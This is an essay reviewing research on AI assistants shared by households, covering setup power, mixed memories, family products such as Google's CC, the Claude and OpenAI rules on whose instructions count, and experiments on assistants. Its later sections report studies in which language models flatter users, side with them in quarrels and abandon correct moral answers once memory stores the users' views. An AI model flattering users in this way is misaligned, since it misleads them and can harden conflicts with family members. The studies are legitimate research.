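### A speaker at the dinner table

Anyone in the room can use an Amazon Echo speaker by saying "Alexa", whereas a phone is in one person's hand at a time. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018) gave an Echo to each of five households for a month and linked it to one member's Amazon account. Three of the households were couples and two were families with two children. A second device saved the minute of sound before each "Alexa" and at least a minute after it, producing over six hours of recordings with about 883 requests.

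The published transcripts come from one family having dinner on Mother's Day. The mother wants to play a game of guessing songs from their opening seconds. Her son, who is about ten, says no. The father points out that it is Mother's Day, which settles whose turn it is, and both parents tell the boy to eat his food. The Echo fails to start the game, so the father, the daughter and the mother each try a different wording, while the others mostly keep quiet so that the request will work. Later, while the mother is looking up another game, the daughter asks for music. Her mother tells her to hold on, but she carries on more loudly and the music starts. The children have a running joke of playing music their parents don't want to hear.

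The Echo gave everyone at the table equal access, so the family controlled its use through conversation, taking turns, giving reasons and sometimes talking over each other. Amazon's software would receive the request for the game but couldn't recognise that the son had objected or that the father had given a reason. It also couldn't sensibly attribute the request to one person's taste, since three people had worked on it.

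The family had owned the Echo for only about a week and knew they were being recorded, so they may have behaved differently later. Still, everybody at the dinner heard each request and could object before the speaker acted on it. A chatbot on a personal phone doesn't give a family that chance. For example, the daughter with the job offer could ask her assistant for advice at midnight without her parents being able to hear or object.

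*You, Me, and IoT* (2020), which began with interviews with 13 people in shared American homes, reports that internet-connected devices both strengthen and strain household relationships.

### The power of whoever installs it

Anyone in the room could speak to the Echo, but its settings belonged to one person's account. In 81 percent of the setup stories that Matthews and colleagues collected, the person who set up a device or account for someone else kept full access to it. One participant, given the pseudonym Maya, set up both her parents' phones. She decided they didn't need passcodes, and she can get into the email accounts she created for them. She also does her father's online banking when he asks. Her father wants this help, but it also lets her see his money and his messages.

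Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, examined control in smart homes, where people operate lights, locks, cameras and heating through apps. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, studied it with an online survey and interviews. They call people who bring new functions into the home "pilots" and everyone else "passengers", and they found that the people who configure the devices often end up with more control over them. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, note that installers may restrict other residents, sometimes unintentionally, even in homes without abuse.

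This power builds up through small steps. The device has to be linked to an account, so the installer uses their own. They accept the privacy terms, which the others may never see, and choose the settings. After that they know how the device works, so the others ask them to change things instead of learning how. Sometimes the others have to ask, because the software doesn't allow them to make changes. For *Control in Context*, Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) interviewed people about running smart homes through several apps. One participant, quoted in a talk on the study, said that if they added a routine in one manufacturer's app, their wife couldn't change it.

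People who never chose the device have even less say. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *I would have to evaluate their objections*, studied tensions between the owners of smart-home devices and people who merely encounter them. As the title suggests, other people can object, but the owner usually decides whether the objection counts.

The person who installs an AI assistant might also control what it remembers about everyone and who can read those memories, and that person isn't always the head of the family. If the daughter set up an assistant for the three of them, as Maya did with the phones, she could gain some power over her parents that she doesn't otherwise have. If her father set it up, he could read what she had asked. Whether either kind of power amounts to domination is an ethical question, but a designer can at least let each adult see the settings and change those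 that affect them.

### Nova, an assistant for the whole family

Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Innovation*, tested Nova, which was closer to a household assistant and was meant to help several family members set goals and keep track of their well-being. The software did not exist yet, so researchers played its part behind the scenes, an approach known as the "Wizard of Oz" method. When a parent wrote a request, one researcher queried ChatGPT or Gemini and a second edited the answer. A third adapted it to what that parent had said in earlier chats and interviews, then posted it as Nova, usually within about a minute.

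Ten families with incomes above $125,000 and children aged six to ten joined, and nine finished. Only parents took part, two from each family except for one single-parent household. For four weeks, each family had its own channel in the workplace chat app Slack, where the parents messaged Nova and each other and kept their to-do lists. They also had a one-hour session every week.

The conversations soon became hard to follow. Parents typed at the same time about different things, replied out of order and returned to old topics. In twenty minutes, one family discussed finding a new home, planning a holiday and potty training, with each parent leading on different topics. Some details mattered only for the holiday, while others, such as food preferences, were worth remembering. The researchers caused part of the confusion by not allowing separate threads, a restriction meant to match the chat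 assistants of the time. They later designed software that sorts a family's chat by topic. That would make the chat easier to read, but a topic called "new home" could still contain two people's conflicting wishes.

Through the chats, the parents also learned about each other's high and low points, and about support their partner needed but hadn't directly asked for. Before the study, they had rarely made time to talk about how the family was doing. They reported progress towards their goals, and when individuals' ratings of their own well-being rose, ratings of the family's well-being rose too. This suggests that an assistant can help both a person and their family, at least in families like these.

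But Nova may not have caused the improvement. The study had no comparison group, and the parents also filled in weekly scorecards, saw each other's scores in interviews and talked to human coaches. Couples who spend an hour a week discussing their family with attentive researchers might improve even without an assistant. Because three people wrote Nova's replies, the study also provides little evidence of how well a language model would manage on its own.

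The parents liked using the assistant to draw up a shortlist but looked to human experience when choosing. Eight of the nine families never asked for a human unprompted, but seven of the nine accepted one when Nova offered. An assistant that offers outside help only when asked may therefore offer it too late.

The study couldn't test how people balance sharing against privacy, because the parents shared one channel. A father who was thinking about leaving his job and didn't want to worry his wife had good reason not to mention it there. The children and any grandparents in the home had no say in what the parents wrote about them. Couples who sign up together for a month of work on their family's well-being are also probably on better terms than most.

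### One memory fed by several people

When several people use one account, personalization goes wrong because the system treats everything done with the account as one person's behaviour. Two individual anecdotes illustrate this. In *Recommendations for all of us*, Butler (2022) describes a kitchen speaker linked to his own music account. His children used it too, and Disney musicals and songs about the game Minecraft began to appear in his playlists. One person Matthews and colleagues interviewed had given his son an iPad that was still signed in to his Google work account, and the boy's YouTube activity then appeared on all the father's devices.

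A father can spot Minecraft songs at once, but errors in an assistant's memory may be harder to notice, and they will be concentrated in the topics other people ask about. Suppose the daughter sends her assistant 200 messages, four of them about health, and her mother borrows the phone to send 20, of which 16 are about health. The mother sent 9 percent of the messages but 80 percent of those about health. If the assistant saves notes in proportion, its picture of the daughter's work and friends will be nearly right, but most of its notes on her health will be about her mother. An auditor of stored memories could make the same mistake, because a note about a symptom doesn't show whether the account holder had it or typed the question for a parent.

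Shared use can also make a disagreement look like one person's indecision. If the daughter writes that she wants to move and her mother later uses the account to ask whether the other city is safe for a young woman living alone, the memory might read "wants to relocate but is anxious about safety". This would accidentally reproduce the unitary household model by merging two people's views. The assistant might then help the daughter work through a fear she doesn't have, when she needs help talking to her mother. The memory can also expose her private information, for example if her father borrows the phone to ask about train times and the answer mentions her job offer.

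An assistant could record who typed each message and whom it concerns, much as Burrell separates these roles. A carer's question about her father's heart medicine should produce a note about him, not about her. But families find it tiresome to identify themselves. One household in the Google study had a separate browser profile for each person and still sometimes used whichever was open. The assistant could instead ask "Is this for you or for somebody else?" when a question doesn't fit what it has stored, and save nothing until it gets an answer.

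Accurate labels would also take away some privacy. On a shared phone, a search for a helpline could have come from anyone, and a woman may depend on that doubt. If the assistant recorded that she had asked, whoever controlled the account could find out. Nirapod hides everything from the family until its owner chooses to share it, which would be a safer default for a shared assistant than one common memory. This default would protect her only if the person who installed the assistant couldn't override it.

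## What current products and company rules provide for households

Companies now sell several products that could serve as a family's assistant, but they use the word "sharing" for different things. A family can share a subscription, with one payment covering everyone and each person keeping a separate assistant. It can share information, with one assistant holding facts from several people. Or it can share authority, with several people having a recognised say in what the assistant does, including when they disagree. A father who adds his daughter to his subscription learns nothing about her plans. If she forwards her job offer to an assistant they both use, he can read it but doesn't gain a veto.

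### Family plans and personal agents

Google One, Google's paid storage plan, lets families share a subscription but little else. According to Google's *Start or stop sharing with your family*, members of a family group can share storage and AI credits. They can see each other's names, photos and email addresses and how much storage each person uses, but not each other's files. Only the plan manager can buy more credits or change the plan. Google explains elsewhere that if the manager removes someone, that person keeps their own account but loses the shared storage, and the other members lose whatever that person added to the family's library.

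Personal agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, also belong to one account. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through the accounts the user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

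Connecting an account may affect people other than the user. If the daughter connects an email address that the whole family uses, or a card that draws on her parents' money, her agent could write in the family's name or spend the family's savings on her instructions alone. In the spending studies it mattered which parent received the money, and it may also matter who instructs an agent that can pay for things.

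Some people already use a single-user agent to run a household. In Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager*, Amanda Caswell describes using it to handle the administration of a family of five. Her calendar had been spread across her phone, the fridge, sticky notes and a chat with her husband, and she reports that the household is now more organized than ever. Her husband and children may well agree. But if only one parent instructs such an agent, most of its information about the rest of the family comes from that parent, just as the daughter's assistant gets most of its information about her father from her.

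### Group chats that leave personal memory out

When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it let up to 20 people talk to each other and the assistant in one conversation. The company said ChatGPT would not use anybody's personal memory in a group chat or save new memories from it. A group could write its own standing instructions for the assistant. Members could remove any other member except the group's creator.

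If the daughter starts a group chat with her parents about the job, the memory rule protects her because ChatGPT can't bring up what she told it at midnight. It leaves out everyone's notes, so her parents can't infer anything from the absence of hers, much like with Nirapod's hidden gallery.

But the assistant then starts without knowing that she badly wants to go, and it might mistake her politeness in front of her father for agreement. The family would also have to explain its circumstances again in every new chat. Although all three can give instructions, none of these rules establishes whose instructions the assistant should follow when they conflict.

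### Speakers that recognise voices

Several people may talk to the same home speaker, so Amazon and Google both let household members record voice profiles. The speaker can then tell who is asking and read out that person's calendar or play that person's music. Google's Voice Match accepts up to six voices on a speaker. Voice profiles should keep children's songs out of a parent's playlists if the children have their own profiles. Google has warned that someone with a similar voice may get another person's results, and mothers and daughters often sound alike. Recognising voices also removes doubt about who asked a question, and some people who share a device rely on that doubt.

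A voice profile affects which information a smart speaker uses, but one person can decide for the whole household whether to have the assistant at all. Once somebody opts in to Gemini for Home, Google's AI for speakers, cameras and other household devices, it becomes available on every eligible device in the home, including any added later, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*. Everyone in the home can use it. In the Axios article *AI moves into family life*, Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says that AI often affects the family as a unit, not just the individual user, and that one person's choice to have an AI device affects the whole household.

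The Google Home app divides authority unequally. An "Admin" can add or remove people and devices, or delete the home from the app. Google recommends this level for trusted partners and people who help manage the home. A "Member" has less control, and an Admin can turn a Member's access to settings or activity data, such as camera history, on or off. On the most expensive plan, Gemini writes a daily summary of what the cameras recorded. If a father is the Admin and hasn't given his daughter access to activity data, he could check when she came home, but she couldn't see the same record. If both parents were Admins, either could make changes without the other's agreement.

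### CC, from one inbox to six people

The closest thing to a household assistant from a large company is Google's CC, which began as a personal assistant. Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025) describes it as an experimental agent that connects to a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and emails a "Your Day Ahead" briefing every morning. According to Google Labs' *CC*, this version could email only its user, even if the user added it to a thread with other people. It also listed only the user on calendar events it created, which Google Labs presented as a privacy measure.

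Google said that more help with running a home was one of users' top requests, and noted that managing a household is often a shared responsibility, with the information spread over several accounts (Lilly, 2026, *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos*). On September 17, 2026, the company relaunched its AI agent CC for families. Its announcement said the aim was to reduce time spent on logistics (Shane, 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*).

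The new CC has its own Google account. Up to six people can share things with that account as they would with a friend's, and CC can access only what each of them chooses to share, according to *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026). They can forward a single email, photo or receipt, or have CC receive everything from a particular sender, such as a school. CC adds dates and tasks to a family calendar and task list. It can also fill in permission slips and plan a week's meals, and it asks for any details it lacks. It builds a memory, which might include the family's usual groceries and favourite restaurants.

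CC used to reply to one person in private, but it now sends all members the same briefing every morning. The briefing covers who needs to be where, what remains to be done and what CC finished the day before. This is useful for school runs, but automatically sharing emails from a chosen sender could reveal plans a member didn't mean to share. Suppose a daughter chose a train company as an automatic sender before a family holiday. If she later books a ticket to a job interview, the confirmation also goes to CC, and her father may read about the trip in the next briefing.

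Letting each member choose what to share protects the person who owns the inbox, but it may not protect the person the email is about. The mother could forward a message about her daughter's medical appointment without asking her. Deleting it afterwards might not help. The first version of CC could keep an email in its memory after the user deleted it from Gmail, and users could fully clear their data only by disconnecting from the service. If the household version works the same way, a member who regrets sharing something would face a harder choice, because other people also depend on that memory.

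Blake (2026), in *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent*, reports that CC responds only to group members and needs permission to share information or take outside actions. Oberoi adds that it doesn't submit forms or payments. A person therefore still has to take the last step, but either parent could presumably take it without asking the other. If the mother wants their son in a Saturday football club and the father doesn't, CC could fill in the form for her, put the practices in the shared calendar and work out the driving times, so that the father would be arguing against a plan everyone had already seen.

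Neither Blake nor Oberoi describes a rule for such disagreements. Oberoi writes that up to six members can "manage and collaborate with" the agent, but doesn't say whether any member can add or remove another or only the person who set it up can. It is also unclear whose "permission" CC needs when it holds information from several people. The mother might be able to release a document that the father shared, or CC might need his consent.

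CC is open only to adults in the United States with personal Google accounts. Teenagers can't join, although much of what a household has to track involves them. Сизов (2026), in *«CC» від Google — це ШІ агент, що допомагає сім'ям вести домашнє господарство*, notes that it may suit larger households in which parents coordinate with grandparents, carers or adult children living at home. An adult daughter in such a household could keep her inbox private, but relatives might ask why she shares so little.

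Most of this information comes from Google's own description. Blake, writing from Canada, could use only the older personal version, and Oberoi cautions that the experiment might not always work as described. Google's description also doesn't show whether the six people who may contribute to CC actually do. If a mother forwarded all the school emails and everyone else only read the result, the family would be sharing information, but she would still be doing most of the work.

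The table sets out what each product lets a household share, going by the companies' own descriptions and the reports above.

| Product | Subscription or access | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google One family plan | Storage and AI credits | Names, photos, email addresses and amount of storage used | The plan manager controls the plan |
| Dots and Muse | One account holder | Whatever that person supplies or connects | The account holder instructs the agent |
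| ChatGPT group chats, as launched | Up to 20 people, each with their own account | The conversation, but no personal memories | Everyone can give instructions, and nobody can remove the creator |
| Gemini for Home | Everyone in the home | Activity data, for those with access | Admins decide who may do what |
| CC for households | Up to six adults | What each member shares, and one briefing for all | Members manage it, with no reported rule for disagreements |

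### Whose instructions the models follow

When a product has no rule for disagreements between household members, the outcome depends on the model and how its developer trained it to treat people. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about this.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (businesses and developers who build products on Claude) and users. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation. Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions from anybody else as information. If the daughter pastes in a message from her father that ends "tell her to turn it down", Claude should take his wish into account but not obey him.

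Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should still care about the father's wellbeing and be honest and considerate towards him, even though he isn't its principal. Anthropic gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude treats the other party decently without representing that party's interests. This works well when the other party is a stranger selling a car. It works less well in a family, because the daughter doesn't want to beat her father. If his agreement is part of what she wants, an assistant can't serve her fully while treating him only as the other side.

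The constitution allows for several users at once. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them and what authority each one has, and this can vary by subject. In Anthropic's example, one user is in charge of a project's design and another of its resources, as in a large organisation. A developer could adapt this for a family by giving the daughter the final say on her job and all three adults a say on the rent. However, Anthropic doesn't say what Claude should do when two users with equal authority over a matter disagree, and most families have no formal hierarchy to settle it.

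OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within firm limits and subject to human oversight, and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of what that is.

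The word "ordinarily" could help the daughter. Suppose she asks her assistant to write an email accepting the job. An assistant that considered only the instruction would write it, but one that also considered her values, and remembered that she never makes big decisions without her parents, might first ask whether she has talked to them. Asking would respect her own wish to involve her parents, but her father's interests would presumably count separately only under harm minimization or care.

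When two people give instructions in one conversation, faithfulness to human intent doesn't settle whose intent comes first. OpenAI says it relies on values because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. But in a family quarrel, people may give many clear instructions that conflict with each other.

Under versions of the Model Spec from 2025, a later instruction could supersede a conflicting earlier one of the same rank. That makes sense for one user who changes her mind, but applied literally to a group chat, it would favour whoever typed last. If the daughter asked for help planning the move and her father then asked for a list of reasons to stay, the assistant would drop her request for his until she wrote again. A sensible model would probably notice that two people were speaking and answer both, but it would be using its own judgment.

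In October 2025, OpenAI also added a section to the Model Spec on respecting real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Similarly, when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic asks it to show that it cares about that person having other sources of support. A model that followed this guidance might be less likely to draw the daughter away from her parents. But both companies are protecting the user. They treat her parents as people who are good for her, and give them no say in the advice.

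## Tests of whether language models side with the user against family or custom

Only tests can show whether a model that has been told to be fair to a user's father actually is. Researchers have tested whether models take the user's side in quarrels, whether they put the user's preference ahead of local custom, and whether stored memories change their answers. A few have also followed users for days or weeks. Single-user personalization would cause entrenchment only if a conversation changed how someone thinks about a shared decision, personalization added to that change, and the change lasted.

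### Quarrels with other people

Social sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's actions and self-image, including in disputes with other people. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common social sycophancy is and how it affects people.

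The researchers first gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers three sets of messages about personal matters. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set contained 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the writer in every post, but the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51 percent of them. The voters had also read only the writer's side, so readers can disagree with a one-sided account.

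Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving model endorsed people about as often as commercial products do. The table shows how much approving replies, compared with disapproving ones, changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

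| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62 percent higher) | −1.45 (28 percent lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43 percent higher) | −1.03 (21 percent lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25 percent higher) | −0.49 (10 percent lower) |

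The effects were smaller for real conflicts, but one point on a seven-point scale is still a large effect for a single short chat. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who got approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who got disapproval. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed author reliably affected these judgments.

After the live chat, participants also rated the approving model's answers higher, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. They often described such models as objective or fair. A developer who trains a model on users' ratings could therefore make it more flattering without meaning to.

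Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering model with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that flattery alone has a weaker effect than the table implies.

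Flattery also doesn't always favour private wants. If the daughter said she had turned down the job for her parents' sake, a flattering model would probably praise her loyalty. Still, some evidence suggests that flattery tends to favour the self. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approving replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective, and Ibrahim and colleagues found their flattering model's advice less prosocial and more self-focused than that of their other models. None of these experiments tested memory or personalization.

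Flattery seems to be less common in ordinary use, at least with one company's assistant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. A version of Claude, used as an automatic grader, found flattery in 9 percent of the conversations and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The grader used a different definition of flattery from the one in the Reddit test, so these figures are not comparable with the 51 percent.

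Anthropic attributed Claude's flattery in relationship conversations to users' one-sided accounts and their tendency to push back. Users argued with Claude in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent on other topics. Claude flattered users in 18 percent of conversations where they pushed back and 9 percent where they didn't. If a daughter kept insisting that her father was being unreasonable, an assistant might eventually agree without learning anything new about him. In difficult test conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6.

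### A custom against a preference

A user can be at odds with another person or with a custom, such as an expectation that unmarried daughters live at home. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a test called PACT for conflicts with custom. Each item describes a social situation in a particular country, a local norm and a personal preference that goes against it, and the model must choose between the two. For instance, a guest at a meal in India would like to start eating while the food is hot, but guests often wait for the host.

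The test has three configurations, and the job offer could fit any of them. In the first, the person acting wants to follow the preference and the other person favours the norm, as when the daughter wants to leave but her father thinks she should stay. In the second, their positions are reversed, so she feels bound to stay and he wants her to go. In the third, both would rather ignore the norm, and they both want her to go even though the neighbours will talk.

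The models differed greatly. Llama chose the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini. OLMo was in between, and DeepSeek and Qwen mostly chose the norm. Mistral almost always chose the norm, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Most of the others chose the preference more often in that third configuration, as one would hope. The models accepted preferences about identity, health or direct communication more readily than those about habit or convenience, so the daughter might get a different answer if she called the job her vocation than if she said it would shorten her commute.

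The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant shifted these tendencies in different directions. It made Llama much more likely to allow preferences, but made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to favor norms. This counts against the idea that assistant training always produces an individualist model.

The country in the scenario mattered more than anyone's age or gender. The models were more willing to allow preferences in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and kept more closely to the norm in East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. They also excused foreigners more often than locals. A daughter who tells an assistant where her family lives could therefore get more traditional advice than one who doesn't, whatever her own parents think.

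Borah and colleagues recruited 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to see what people would choose. The participants made 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios, covering both what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. When the models answered the same questions, Qwen, GPT and Llama chose the norm more often than people did. Only OLMo strongly favoured the preference. Two of the three models that chose the norm too often were the ones that had allowed preferences most often in the main test, so a model can be more permissive than other models and still be stricter than people.

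People disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country. An outsider may know a rule about Indian meals without knowing, as an Indian would, that some families ignore it. Models were poor at recognising which questions divided people. The best, GPT, reached a correlation of only 0.24 with the spread of human answers. An assistant that told the daughter what "her culture" expects would therefore be most likely to oversimplify when speaking to someone from that culture.

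PACT covers customs such as removing shoes, tipping and covering one's hair, and few of its scenarios are as serious as leaving home. Five of the six main models were small, although checks on larger ones found similar patterns across the configurations. The forced choice rules out what a good adviser might suggest first, such as asking the host whether it is all right to start or asking the father what worries him. PACT shows that models do not uniformly push users towards their private preferences, but it can't show how any of them would handle a real family negotiation.

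### What memory adds

The most direct test of whether personalization makes a model side with the user is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot in place of their usual one for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten conflicts adapted from posts that the Reddit forum had judged against the writer. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile built from them. A reply counted as flattering only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

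| Model | Flattering replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 percent | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 percent | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 percent | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 percent | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 percent | No significant change | No significant change |

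For three of the models, a short profile of the student raised flattery far more than the conversations it was drawn from. The conversations contained everything in the profile and more, so knowledge of the student is unlikely to be the cause. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the information. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the student made some models more flattering, by 15 points in Llama's case. GPT 5.1 did not become more flattering when given a memory profile. The researchers made their own profiles because companies don't give outsiders access to the memory inside their products. All five models date from 2025.

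Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems that developers can add to their assistants. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a personal rule that would justify an act most people consider wrong. After each system saved memories from the conversation, the researchers asked a model a related question and measured how often it abandoned a correct answer for the one the user's belief implied.

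On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7 percent of the time when given the whole conversation, but 41.2, 34.3 and 18.1 percent of the time with the three memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6 to 40.2 percent with the worst system. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2's rate stayed below 4 percent. Models may be less likely to abandon a fact than a moral judgment, and most family decisions depend on judgment.

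Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the systems condense a conversation. The systems save the user's claim but often drop the assistant's objection. With one system, Mem0, the later error rate was almost the same with a critical assistant (42.1 percent) as with a supportive one (43.7 percent), but it fell to 6.9 percent when the user accepted the criticism. Suppose the daughter writes in anger one night that adults shouldn't need their parents' permission for anything, and the assistant replies that she usually wants her parents involved. If the memory keeps only what she wrote, the assistant may base next month's advice on that rule.

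The same mechanism can work in the family's favour. Correct stored beliefs fixed 72 to 87 percent of the models' wrong answers to moral questions. A user's note such as "we decide big things together" might influence the assistant as much as a complaint about her father. Memory seems to strengthen whatever the user has said, so its effect on a family depends on what she tells the assistant and what the assistant saves.

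A stored preference can be accurate and still not apply to a request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong beat and asks for something to fall asleep to. The study asked four models to judge whether a preference should be ignored, inform the answer or determine it. When the preference should have been ignored, people recognised this 86 percent of the time and the models only 6 to 38 percent, although the prompt told the models to check whether each memory applied. When several preferences were stored, people judged all of them correctly 73 percent of the time, and no model did so more than 6 percent of the time.

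One common result was what Feng and colleagues call a filter bubble, in which the assistant keeps to a stored preference even when broader suggestions would also suit the request. A daughter who asked where to take her parents for their anniversary, for example, might get a list of her own favourite restaurants. This would be a minor case of an assistant putting private wants into a shared decision. The problem looks fixable, since having models first work out what the user meant by the request resolved nearly 80 percent of the bad cases the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant.

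Laboratory tests may overstate how much personalization people encounter. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 800 Americans ask their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts the same 13 questions in spring 2025. When asked for five cuisines, ChatGPT included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of 387 people. The researchers found very little tailoring by race or gender, less than simulated studies had suggested. Memory features have expanded since then, so a repeat of the study might find more tailoring.

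In a separate survey of 1,200 people, Black participants and women wanted more tailoring to their identity than white participants and men did, and they also worried more about stereotypes. A user from a close-knit immigrant family could have similar reasons for both. An assistant that ignores her background may advise her as if she lived alone, while one that guesses from it may wrongly assume that she defers to her family. Correcting what the assistant remembers about her would help, but 68 percent of active ChatGPT users in the study did not know it had a memory.

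### Days and weeks of advice

While these experiments on memory measured what models write, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects on users. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed their relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used a model with memory of earlier sessions, another used a model with a profile from a long questionnaire about the participant's life, and a third used a model with no information about them.

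Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it had no detectable effect on how close they felt to the model, their regret about what they had shared or their confidence in their own abilities. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the model each day and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate. Repeated use may have caused these increases, but it is hard to be sure without a group that used no AI.

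Both personalized groups were less willing to take the model's advice after the first session. The memory-based model had nothing to remember yet, which suggests that the instruction to personalize caused this, as in the student study. People whose model had a memory also began to reveal personal information at a faster rate than the others. By the end, people whose model had a questionnaire profile were more comfortable asking experts, and perhaps friends, for advice than those in the unpersonalized group. If a detailed profile quickly drew people away from others, this group should have been less comfortable asking them.

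The trial was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. An effect of 0.1 would be hard to notice in one person but could matter across millions. A simple comparison would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect it reliably. An earlier trial by Kirk and others, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, also found no effect of memory on users' social and emotional health, though memory did make people see the AI more as a friend than a tool.

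Flattery had clearer effects over a longer period. In the main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or had none. The models kept no memory between conversations, so the trial tested flattery without personalization. Afterward, users of the flattering model were somewhat less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask close friends and family. But they spent as much time with others as before, and they were no less humble about their own opinions.

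In a shorter experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the flattering model expected to need slightly more effort to make someone close to them understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (0.26). If a pleasant half-hour with her assistant leaves the daughter feeling that she has discussed the job enough, she may come to dinner with her mind made up. The researchers asked only what people expected, so nobody knows how many still had the conversation.

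### AI individualism and the case for entrenchment

*I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI individualism" for the broader trend of people tailoring an AI to their own needs and turning to it for support they might otherwise seek from others. The idea extends the sociologist Barry Wellman's "networked individualism", in which the internet lets each person build their own scattered network instead of relying on one local group.

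The study collected written answers from 169 people in the United States and Britain who had customized an assistant such as ChatGPT or Character.ai. Many said customizing it gave them a sense of ownership and control, and some wanted it to be an extension of themselves. Others customized it to argue with them more. Skjuve and colleagues warn that this feeling of control may be "pseudo-autonomy", because the company still decides what users can change and how the system responds.

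This is useful as a description of what some users value, but weak evidence that assistants make anyone more individualistic. The study deliberately recruited people who had customized an AI and asked them, among other things, what the best part of it was. These people may already have been unusually independent. The study collected answers only once, so it can't show a change, and it had no comparison group. Tailoring an assistant to oneself also isn't necessarily individualistic, since a person can use it to be a better daughter.

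It is well established that a single exchange with an approving model can leave people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends than an exchange with a disapproving one. Personalization has a well-established effect only on what models write. Memory makes some models flatter users more or follow users' stated beliefs, and leaves others unchanged. The effects of personalization on people were mostly too small to detect after five days. No study has shown a lasting change in how people see themselves, and no published trial seems to have measured self-construal, or who takes part in family decisions, over months of using a personalized assistant.

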